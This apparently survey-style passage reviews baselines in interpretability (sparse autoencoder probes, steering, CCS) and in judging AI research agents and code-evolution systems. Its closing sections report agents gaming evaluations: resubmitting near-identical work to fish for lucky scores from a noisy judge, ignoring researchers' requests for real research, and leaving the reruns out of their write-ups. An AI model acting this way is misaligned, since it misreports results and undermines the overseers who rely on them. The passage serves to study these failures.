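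They expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful concepts might prevent overfitting. They tried training sets of as few as two examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels for up to half the examples, and test texts that differed from the training texts. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. One latent shows why SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar text. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French.

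Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in a passage, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they changed the baseline to weigh every token in the passage, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had also covered the whole passage, but it took the highest value of each raw activation, which works poorly.

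*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to perform better. An AI research agent that wrote up each promising result before looking for a stronger baseline would have reported several improvements that did not exist.

Studies that favour SAEs may still be right about their own set-ups. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that these studies differ from that of Kantamneni and colleagues in how they combine tokens, select latents and build the baseline. Newer SAEs have improved little on these tasks. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on a standard SAE benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations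 built from known features, so the right answers were certain. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1).

### AxBench

Some researchers also hoped to use SAEs for *steering*, changing what a model writes by altering its activations while it runs. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested both steering and the detection of concepts in text in *AxBench* (2025). They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two from each of two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples, half of which contained the concept.

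One of their baselines, *difference-in-means*, takes a single subtraction:

w = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

To detect the concept, a researcher measures how far a new text's activations point along w. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of w to the activations. A multiple that is too small does nothing, and one that is too large produces nonsense. Wu and colleagues chose the multiple on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half.

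A language model gave the steered text three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
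| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it far better than any SAE did. On the detection test, a baseline based on word counts, which uses nothing from inside the language model, scored within 0.03 of the best method. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

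The table also shows that much of the SAEs' poor detection came from their descriptions. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tended to be about particular words and miss abstract ideas. But using labelled examples to choose the latent did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark had underrated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these latents scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, though still below prompting. The SAE and LoRA scores are not directly comparable because they come from different concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are simple,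 and prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts. Still, SAE steering now came close to prompting at getting the concept into the text, so poor descriptions of the latents probably explain much of the original result.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on recognising when a user intends harm, a task with a direct safety use. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test requests contained unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for words in a dangerous request.

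A linear probe scored an AUC of about 0.999 on the new requests. No single latent could even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they thought a probe with few concepts would pick up fewer accidental patterns. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

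They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On the training data it did almost as well as a probe on the original activations, but on the new requests its AUC was 0.048 lower. The SAE's reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed to classify unfamiliar requests.

Because the baseline's score was nearly perfect, this test could show that SAEs were worse but could hardly show that they were better. Smith and colleagues also cited similar failures by other teams, and the rarity of convincing successes, when they announced that their team would give SAE research a lower priority.

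These researchers had a stake in the method they were testing, unlike most of the critics in the biology and earthquake cases. Several of them had built the SAEs, which makes the negative result more credible. Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study of 113 tasks, so the two results are not fully independent.

### Running the tool on an untrained network

Another baseline tests whether an interpretability tool's output depends on what the network learned. Researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers and run the tool again. If the output is just as convincing, it cannot be evidence of learning. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer.

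In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the activations of trained language models with SAEs trained on those of randomised models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several randomised versions of each. They had a language model describe a sample of each SAE's latents, then tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated each latent. Descriptions of latents from the randomised models often scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially among the larger models.

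In a further control, the researchers gave the trained network random noise in place of the numbers that normally represent each token. The score fell to near chance, which shows that it is not high for everything. A random network probably scores well because text already has a structure, which even an untrained network preserves. For example, if a latent responds only to the word "Tuesday", a language model can describe it accurately whether or not the network has learned anything about days of the week.

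Heap and colleagues did find a way to distinguish trained networks from random ones, by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represented more abstract ideas. In random networks it stayed low. The SAEs had therefore captured something that came from training, but the usual score did not detect it. Mejia and colleagues found the same kind of fault in measures of gene perturbation.

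In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations were fixed at random values. In another, called "soft-frozen", each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In their headline comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

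These numbers make the SAEs look more random than they were. Most of the closest matches came from the soft-frozen version, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. With fully fixed directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for a trained one, and was clearly worse at editing facts. The probing result is stronger, because even the fully fixed version matched a trained SAE at one of the settings tested. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

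An AI research agent could easily exploit this weakness without anyone intending it, because it works by *hill-climbing*, keeping changes that raise a score and discarding the rest. If a random network nearly matches that score, a long series of improvements may have nothing to do with understanding the model.

### Known and unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these baselines test the wrong use. *Position* (2025) argues that probing and steering start from a concept somebody has already named, whereas the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe cannot do this because it needs labels. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks made a related objection. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones, so the probing results provide little evidence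 of how well SAEs break activations down into concepts. Smith and colleagues concede part of this, and say they have become less sure that even an ideal SAE should win such a test.

Some evidence supports the defenders' view. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before training any of the probes they reported, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

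Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries, then looked for a simpler way to make them. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE latent led them to notice that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They then ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw in the dataset. Both methods also uncovered wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but on the mislabelled sentences a single SAE latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the logistic regression did.

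Simple baselines have weakened other demonstrations too. Marks and colleagues had used SAEs to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender. A person picked out the latents about gender, which were then removed. This needed no gender labels, an advantage few other methods seemed to offer. But deleting gendered words from the text later proved effective too. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than it had seemed, and became less confident that the method would work on harder tasks, but still thinks the argument for it is sound. When investigators audited a model for hidden problems in another exercise, searching text by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

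Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to discovery. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. Real activations are more complicated than these, but the result is a problem for the defenders, since a concept that nobody has thought of is more likely to be rare.

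The defenders are right that a linear probe is a poor baseline for discovery. A better baseline would be the number of real problems another team finds in the same amount of time using text search, clustering or ordinary probes. An SAE with random parts would be a useful null model, because it also produces latents with plausible descriptions.

### A probe for truth without labels

Labels are a particular problem when a model may know things that people do not. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), was an attempt to find what a model believes without telling it any answers. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". A probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺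 and p⁻. If the probe is tracking truth, the two should add up to 1, and one of them should be near 0. Training therefore minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises answers close to 50–50. Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a model other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can track any yes-or-no property of the questions and make both terms of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss zero. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains the letter q and 0 if it does not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will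 find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS had previously been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its accuracy on this fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random seeds, could now tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. (They may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, as Farquhar and colleagues note.)

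Results from a simple baseline had already suggested that the consistency conditions contributed little. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. In their own tests, the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain. Most of the performance seems to have come from pairing the "Yes" and "No" versions, which both methods do.

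*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how the probe gets distracted. Before training, CCS removes the most obvious difference between the two versions, the answer word. The probe then tends to find the next most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge.

CCS is still used, including in methods that AI research agents have devised, and newer approaches have had the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's new method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model linked the sun to quality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods on political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all but one of the methods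 gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

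## Choosing the baseline for a result found by an AI agent

When an AI research agent reports that its new method beats an old one, the agent has usually chosen, set up and run the old method itself. If its task is to reach a high score, improving the old method does not help it do so. Someone else therefore has to check whether the comparison was fair, and what counts as fair depends on the claim.

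If the claim is that the *method* is better, the baseline is the best earlier method, carefully tuned, regardless of how the agent found the new one. If the claim is that the *agent system* is good at discovery, the baseline is a simpler search with the same language model and budget. A new method can beat everything published before it and still be weak evidence for the system that found it, because the model might have produced something just as good if asked a few hundred times. Another option is to compare the system with human researchers, as Anthropic did with its automated alignment researchers.

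### Giving the old method the same chances

To test whether a method is better, a researcher has to match five things:

1. *The opponent.* Use the best earlier method for this task, including plain ones, which may not be the one the agent happened to know.
2. *Tuning.* Count how many settings the agent tried for the new method, and try as many for the old one.
3. *Computing.* Allow both methods the same training time and the same cost per prediction.
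4. *Data.* Train both on the same examples. If the agent removed mislabelled examples, the old method should also get the cleaned set.
5. *Feedback.* Count how often each method's developer saw a score. An agent that submits ten versions and sees ten scores has an advantage over a researcher who submitted once.

Tuning alone can create a convincing false gain. Suppose the old and new methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each depends on settings such as the learning rate. Across all reasonable settings, each method's accuracy follows a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent tries 40 settings of the new method and reports the best. The best of 40 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score is 80 + 2.16 × 2 = 84.3%.

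| Settings tried for the old method | Its expected best score | Apparent gain of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 83.1% | 1.2 points |
| 40 | 84.3% | 0 |

Repeating the runs or using fresh test data would not expose this error. Unlike the random variation between seeds, the differences between settings are real, so a good learning rate will still be good next time. The only remedy is to tune the old method too. Giving both methods the same number of tries is still only roughly fair, since an established method may come with defaults that people have refined for years.

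### Code evolution against repeated sampling

In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues tested whether *code evolution* systems, which use a language model to rewrite programs over many rounds, are good at discovery. They used two baselines: independent sampling, which keeps the best of many separate programs, and sequential sampling, which also shows the model three randomly chosen working programs from the previous batch. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs until it selects the final one. ShinkaEvolve, the main code evolution system in the comparison, has dozens of method-specific settings, while sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

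The searches in the main comparisons used Gemini 2.5 models, except in the experiment on competition mathematics, where ShinkaEvolve also used o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and another rival, ADAS, used GPT-4o. The researchers limited whichever resource was scarce in each domain:

| Domain | Limit | Rival | Result for the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 4, sequential on 6 |
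| Scaffolds for competition mathematics | 50 scaffolds for the baseline, about 60 to 90 evaluations for the rivals | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | Independent sampling was level with ShinkaEvolve |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 2, sequential on 6 |
| Ten problems from programming contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | Each baseline won on 8 |

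Independent sampling was clearly weaker than AIDE in the machine learning competitions, where it helps to build on earlier attempts. It also had a slightly worse average rank than ShinkaEvolve on the mathematical problems. Sequential sampling was competitive in all three domains where the researchers tried it.

The scaffold experiment shows why the two claims need different baselines. A scaffold is a fixed series of model calls for answering a question. Each system searched for a good scaffold, and GPT-4.1-nano answered the questions. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, so its more complex search gave no advantage. In the original comparison, both scaffolds also did worse on new questions than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. A researcher who compared only the search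 systems would have missed that none of them had found a scaffold worth using.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that the effect of a helpful prompt can be mistaken for that of a better search method. One of the mathematical problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem includes expert hints. The system reached its developers' published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Giving the hints to every system would also have been unfair, because both baselines did slightly worse with them, so the researchers used the plain prompt for every system. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct errors that their own system tends to make.

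The researchers concluded that the search space mattered more than the search method. The *search space* is the set of answers a program can express, which depends on how the problem is formulated. In one problem, the systems had to lower a bound by choosing a few coefficients of a function. AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind's code evolution system), ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem by hand to allow more coefficients and avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, a far larger improvement than any of the systems had achieved before.

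The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. Results improved with a wider search space on only one problem. For three others, the researchers narrowed the space, and all the systems then got similar, worse results. The systems also did not always reach the same limit. In the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve found 593 in 11 dimensions, while no system with a $20 budget got past 438. This gap shows that $20 was not enough to reach the limit, but not that AlphaEvolve's search was better, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

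### When a more elaborate search wins

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues compared three code evolution methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using GPT-5 mini. Evolution won clearly on one, the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle between any three of them as large as possible. All three methods beat sampling there by 23% to 28%. On the other four tasks the advantage was 5% or less, and in one case sampling was slightly ahead. The researchers' explanation is that on Heilbronn a good program keeps improving with further editing, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

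The paper gave evolution and independent sampling equal budgets in tokens, not equal numbers of programs. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With equal numbers of programs, evolution would get about six times as much computing. The correction mattered less than the paper's abstract suggests, since it reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Checking the winning programs made a bigger difference. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one method had seemed five times as good as sampling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, the advantage was 2%.

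By the end of the test, sampling had almost stopped improving but evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution. How a system divides its budget also matters. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, reported that on one task the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (September 2026) also found that evolution beat repeated prompting, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing control programs for mobile networks. Over a budget of 64 programs, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. The study matched the number of programs but not the number of tokens, so evolution may have used more computing.

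Beating independent sampling does not show that every part of a system is useful. In the study by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling scored 0.0334 on a Heilbronn problem, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and sequential sampling 0.0365. Building on earlier programs helped, but choosing them at random was good enough. Gupta, Lei and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (July 2026). They ran 30 search designs on three mathematical problems with four open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Their baseline repeatedly rewrote the best program so far. After they corrected for the number of designs tried, no design was reliably better across models and problems, and the full version of OpenEvolve, a popular open system, came last. Starting several designs at once and dropping the weak ones early raised the average score slightly, from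 84.35% to 85.75%.

Ordinary tuning can also explain progress late in a run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs and adjusted only their numerical constants, using a standard tuning algorithm and 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from earlier in the run raised that program's score to 0.886. The runs covered five models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

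The strongest recent results come from *AgentDiscover* (October 2026), in which Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues gave a coding agent a database of its past attempts and let it decide what to read, what to test and when to start afresh. One task was to speed up a program on a simulated processor. With Claude Opus 5 and $100, the agent got the program down to 960 cycles, compared with 1,098 for the best of four rival systems that used the same model and budget. In repeated runs on nine tasks, it had the best average on all nine. This is good evidence that the agent searches better than its rivals. But the main comparisons don't include independent sampling on the same budget, so they don't show how much any of these systems improves on repeated attempts by Claude Opus 5 alone.

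### When the winning method is an ensemble

In *When AI Designs AI*, published in August 2026, Yang, Yang and colleagues asked whether agents can design better machine learning methods than people. They tested six agents on six tasks, with and without relevant papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. Three of the agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro or GLM 5.2. The others were Codex and MLEvolve, both with GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5. Ten configurations matched or beat the best human result: eight on recognising emotions in text, one on identifying birds in photographs and one on weather forecasting.

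The best method in each of those ten configurations was an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several models. Ensembles usually improve accuracy because the models make partly different mistakes, which cancel out. If k models have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of their predictions has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

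Averaging the predictions of five models, whose errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, lowers the error variance to 0.6σ². This is a 40% reduction without any new idea about the task. Researchers have known about averaging for decades and can apply it to almost any method, including the one that held the human record.

The right baseline is therefore an ensemble of the old method, with as many models and as much tuning as the agent's. The agent's design has contributed something more if it outscores this ensemble, but if the scores match, the gain came from combining models. Yang and colleagues compared the agents with the best published human scores and did not report a test against such an ensemble. Unless the human methods were already ensembles, their comparison can't separate the effect of the agents' designs from the effect of combining models. The margins were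 small enough for this to matter. On the emotion task, the best agent scored 0.564 on an F1 measure, and the human record was 0.552.

The agents and the human researchers also worked under different conditions. Each agent could submit up to ten solutions and see the score of each, and the study reported the best. But each agent had only 24 hours on a single older GPU, which may partly explain why the agents did much worse than people on some of the other tasks. Someone who just wants a better emotion classifier can use the agent's ensemble regardless of these issues, but the missing baseline matters to anyone who takes the ten results as evidence that agents design better methods.

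### Baselines that the agent did not choose

A benchmark can supply the baselines itself so that an agent cannot pick weak ones. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five well-regarded conference papers from 2025, kept each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods, and removed the new method it proposed. An agent had to invent its own method and beat the baselines. The withheld method showed what human researchers had achieved from the same starting point.

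An agent based on GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest supplied baseline in 1 of the 15 runs. In that run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, the agent scored 0.589 on one measure, beating both the supplied baseline (0.448) and the withheld method (0.463). But on a second version of the same measure it scored below the baseline, 0.525 against 0.573, so the reported improvement of 11.5% averages a large gain and a smaller loss.

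The choice of baseline also changes how failures look. In a task on learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent started with a working baseline that scored 86.8% accuracy, and its best run scored 80.4%. It would have done better to submit the baseline unchanged. Compared only with the withheld method, which scored 88.0%, the same run looks close to success because it reached 91% of that accuracy.

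In some runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent a short description of the withheld idea. It still did not beat the baselines, which suggests that it struggled mainly with carrying out experiments. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex were similarly unreliable. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rate of 1 in 15 is out of date, but the design of the test is still useful.

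### Measuring novelty

A method can beat a well-tuned baseline without containing a new idea, so a claim of novelty needs a separate comparison, with the nearest published method. Yang and colleagues made this comparison systematically. For each task they divided methods into modules, such as how a method prepares data or combines predictions, and recorded which option each method used. The distance of an agent's method a from a set H of human methods is then

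d(a, H) = the smallest number of modules in which a differs from any method in H

An agent that copies a published method and adds an ensemble has a distance of 1. Measured against 327 human reference entries across the six tasks, 45.3% of the agents' methods had a distance of 0 and 28.4% had a distance of 1. Only 3.2% did not fit the scheme, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. The measure ignores details within a module, so it can miss a clever variation. It also needs a baseline, because most human papers probably change only a module or two as well. Measuring each paper's distance from the methods published before it would show whether the agents are unusually derivative.

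Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) judged novelty directly in *Beyond Final Scores*, also published in August. They ran seven models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0) on 36 engineering and research tasks. They kept the best of three attempts for each model and task, which gave 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes and experiment notes and sorted the solutions into eight categories. The researchers reviewed every solution it labelled novel and kept the label only if the central idea clearly went beyond established approaches to the task.

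Three solutions passed. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving and then correcting the result. The components were familiar, but Li and colleagues judged that standard approaches would not have led to this use of them. Another 111 solutions combined several known techniques, and 16 exploited shortcuts in the scoring. GPT-5.5 produced half of those 16.

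Three is probably an undercount, because the researchers checked only the solutions that the judge had called novel, not those it had rejected. They also didn't put human solutions to such tasks through the same review, and perhaps few would pass. Li and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to more open-ended science, because every task asked for a better score on a fixed measure, and combining known techniques can often achieve that.

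An agent's description of its method is a poor guide to whether the method is new. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts at the task on learning without forgetting, in which the agent gave its methods names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. Every attempt combined the same two known techniques, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier categories.

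## Repeated trials, leakage and held-out tests

Even a comparison that is fair to the old method can mislead, because every score contains some chance error. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to pick a variant whose score was greatly inflated by chance. Statisticians call this upward bias a *selection effect*. It grows with the number of attempts and the noise in the scores, and some agents exploit it knowingly.

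### The best of 150 worthless variants

Suppose an agent scores 150 variants of a method, none any better than the original, and each score has a chance error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. That much error is ordinary. A method that is right for 84% of patients will have about that much in a test on 1,300 patients, even if retraining gives exactly the same model. On average the variants appear to gain nothing, but the best one appears to gain about 2.6 points.

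If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected error of the best score is at most

σ × √(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of variants. This limit is easy to calculate but somewhat too high:

| Variants scored | Expected false gain of the best (points) | Upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

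The false gain rises slowly with the number of attempts, but in direct proportion to the noise. Halving the noise would cut it from 2.6 points to 1.3. To get the same reduction by trying fewer variants, the agent would have to stop after six or seven.

The middle column assumes that the errors are independent. Variants tested on the same patients usually break this assumption, because an easy group of patients raises every variant's score. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The upper limit does not depend on independence.

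However, it fails once the agent uses earlier scores to build its next attempt. If an agent submits 150 lists of random answers for 1,000 patients, half of whom return, the best list should score about 54%. But the agent can flip every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 150 lists for each patient. The combined list will score about 62% on these patients, although the agent used only random guesses and the scorer's feedback. It would score about 50% on any other patients.

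*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly request scores on one validation set and use each score to decide what to try next. In principle, their final score could be far above their true performance. In ordinary machine learning research the gap seems to stay small, and the paper investigates compression as a possible explanation. There are fewer methods with short descriptions than with long ones, so it is less likely that one of the short ones will score well by luck.

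A fresh test of the winner removes the false gain. If the agent scores its best variant again on patients who played no part in the search, the expected gain is zero, give or take a point. In practice, some variants really are better than others. If their true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, a fresh test returns on average this share of the winner's apparent gain:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

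If τ is half a point and σ is one point, the share is a fifth. The best of 150 variants then appears to gain 3.0 points but gains 0.6 on the fresh test.

Research agents do lose performance this way. MLE-bench gives them past machine learning competitions, where they search using a validation score and are graded on separate test data. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment that chose each agent's final submission by its test score, which a real competitor cannot see. This raised the share of attempts that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that increase is also a selection effect, since the highest test score is partly luck. The rest came from good solutions that agents had found but passed over for worse ones with higher validation scores.

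Agents also build on false gains. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from agents trying to train a small language model faster. Only 16% of the experiments that the agents read as improvements had beaten the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of them. In a set of chip design tasks, 29% of the supposed improvements were real, but so were 20% of the results that the agents had read as no improvement, so their verdicts were of little use. Luck is one possible cause of these mistakes. Another is that an agent compares a new result with the original version and forgets that it has since done better.

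### Agents that resubmitted the same work

The research group Epoch AI found agents producing false gains on purpose. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the evaluation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training. The technique had to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch then compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either agent to have seen it, and neither agent had internet access.

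On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%, and that remaining gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

*Beyond fabrication* cites this evaluation, InnovationEval, as a case where agents knowingly picked the best of many near-identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention reruns at all. Both write-ups also explained mechanisms in detail that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms.

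The comparison rests on a single technique, SDPO, which was a published success. Most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail and go unpublished, so an average human project might also achieve only a small share of SDPO's gain. The 15% is therefore hard to interpret as a comparison with human researchers, but this does not excuse the flaws in the write-ups.

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described similar behaviour in August 2026. In each of its runs, four to six Claude agents worked on a problem for up to about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. Each submission was scored on a held-out measure, and the agents could see the scores on a leaderboard.

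One task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another system's output, scored each version. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text until a copy got a new high score. The copies were equally good, so the rise in score came from luck. If the errors were independent, 150 copies would raise the top score by about 2.6 times the judge's noise.

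The researchers intervened to ask for real research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run, with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, went much the same way.

In another task, agents had to teach a model artificial concepts, and the score was accuracy on held-out data rather than a judge's rating. One agent called the measure "noise-dominated" and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row. Another ignored the public measure and worked directly on the held-out one. The researcher in charge had thought the run went well, and the method did improve, so the team learned of these episodes only when it questioned copies of the agents about what they were doing.

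The held-out data gave limited protection in these runs because the agents saw a score after every submission, which in effect made the data a validation set. In the most successful of the three runs that Arcadia described, the score reached its maximum almost immediately. The agents then made harder tests of their own and improved their method against those. The three runs were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common any of this is.

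### Four tests of two AI scientist systems

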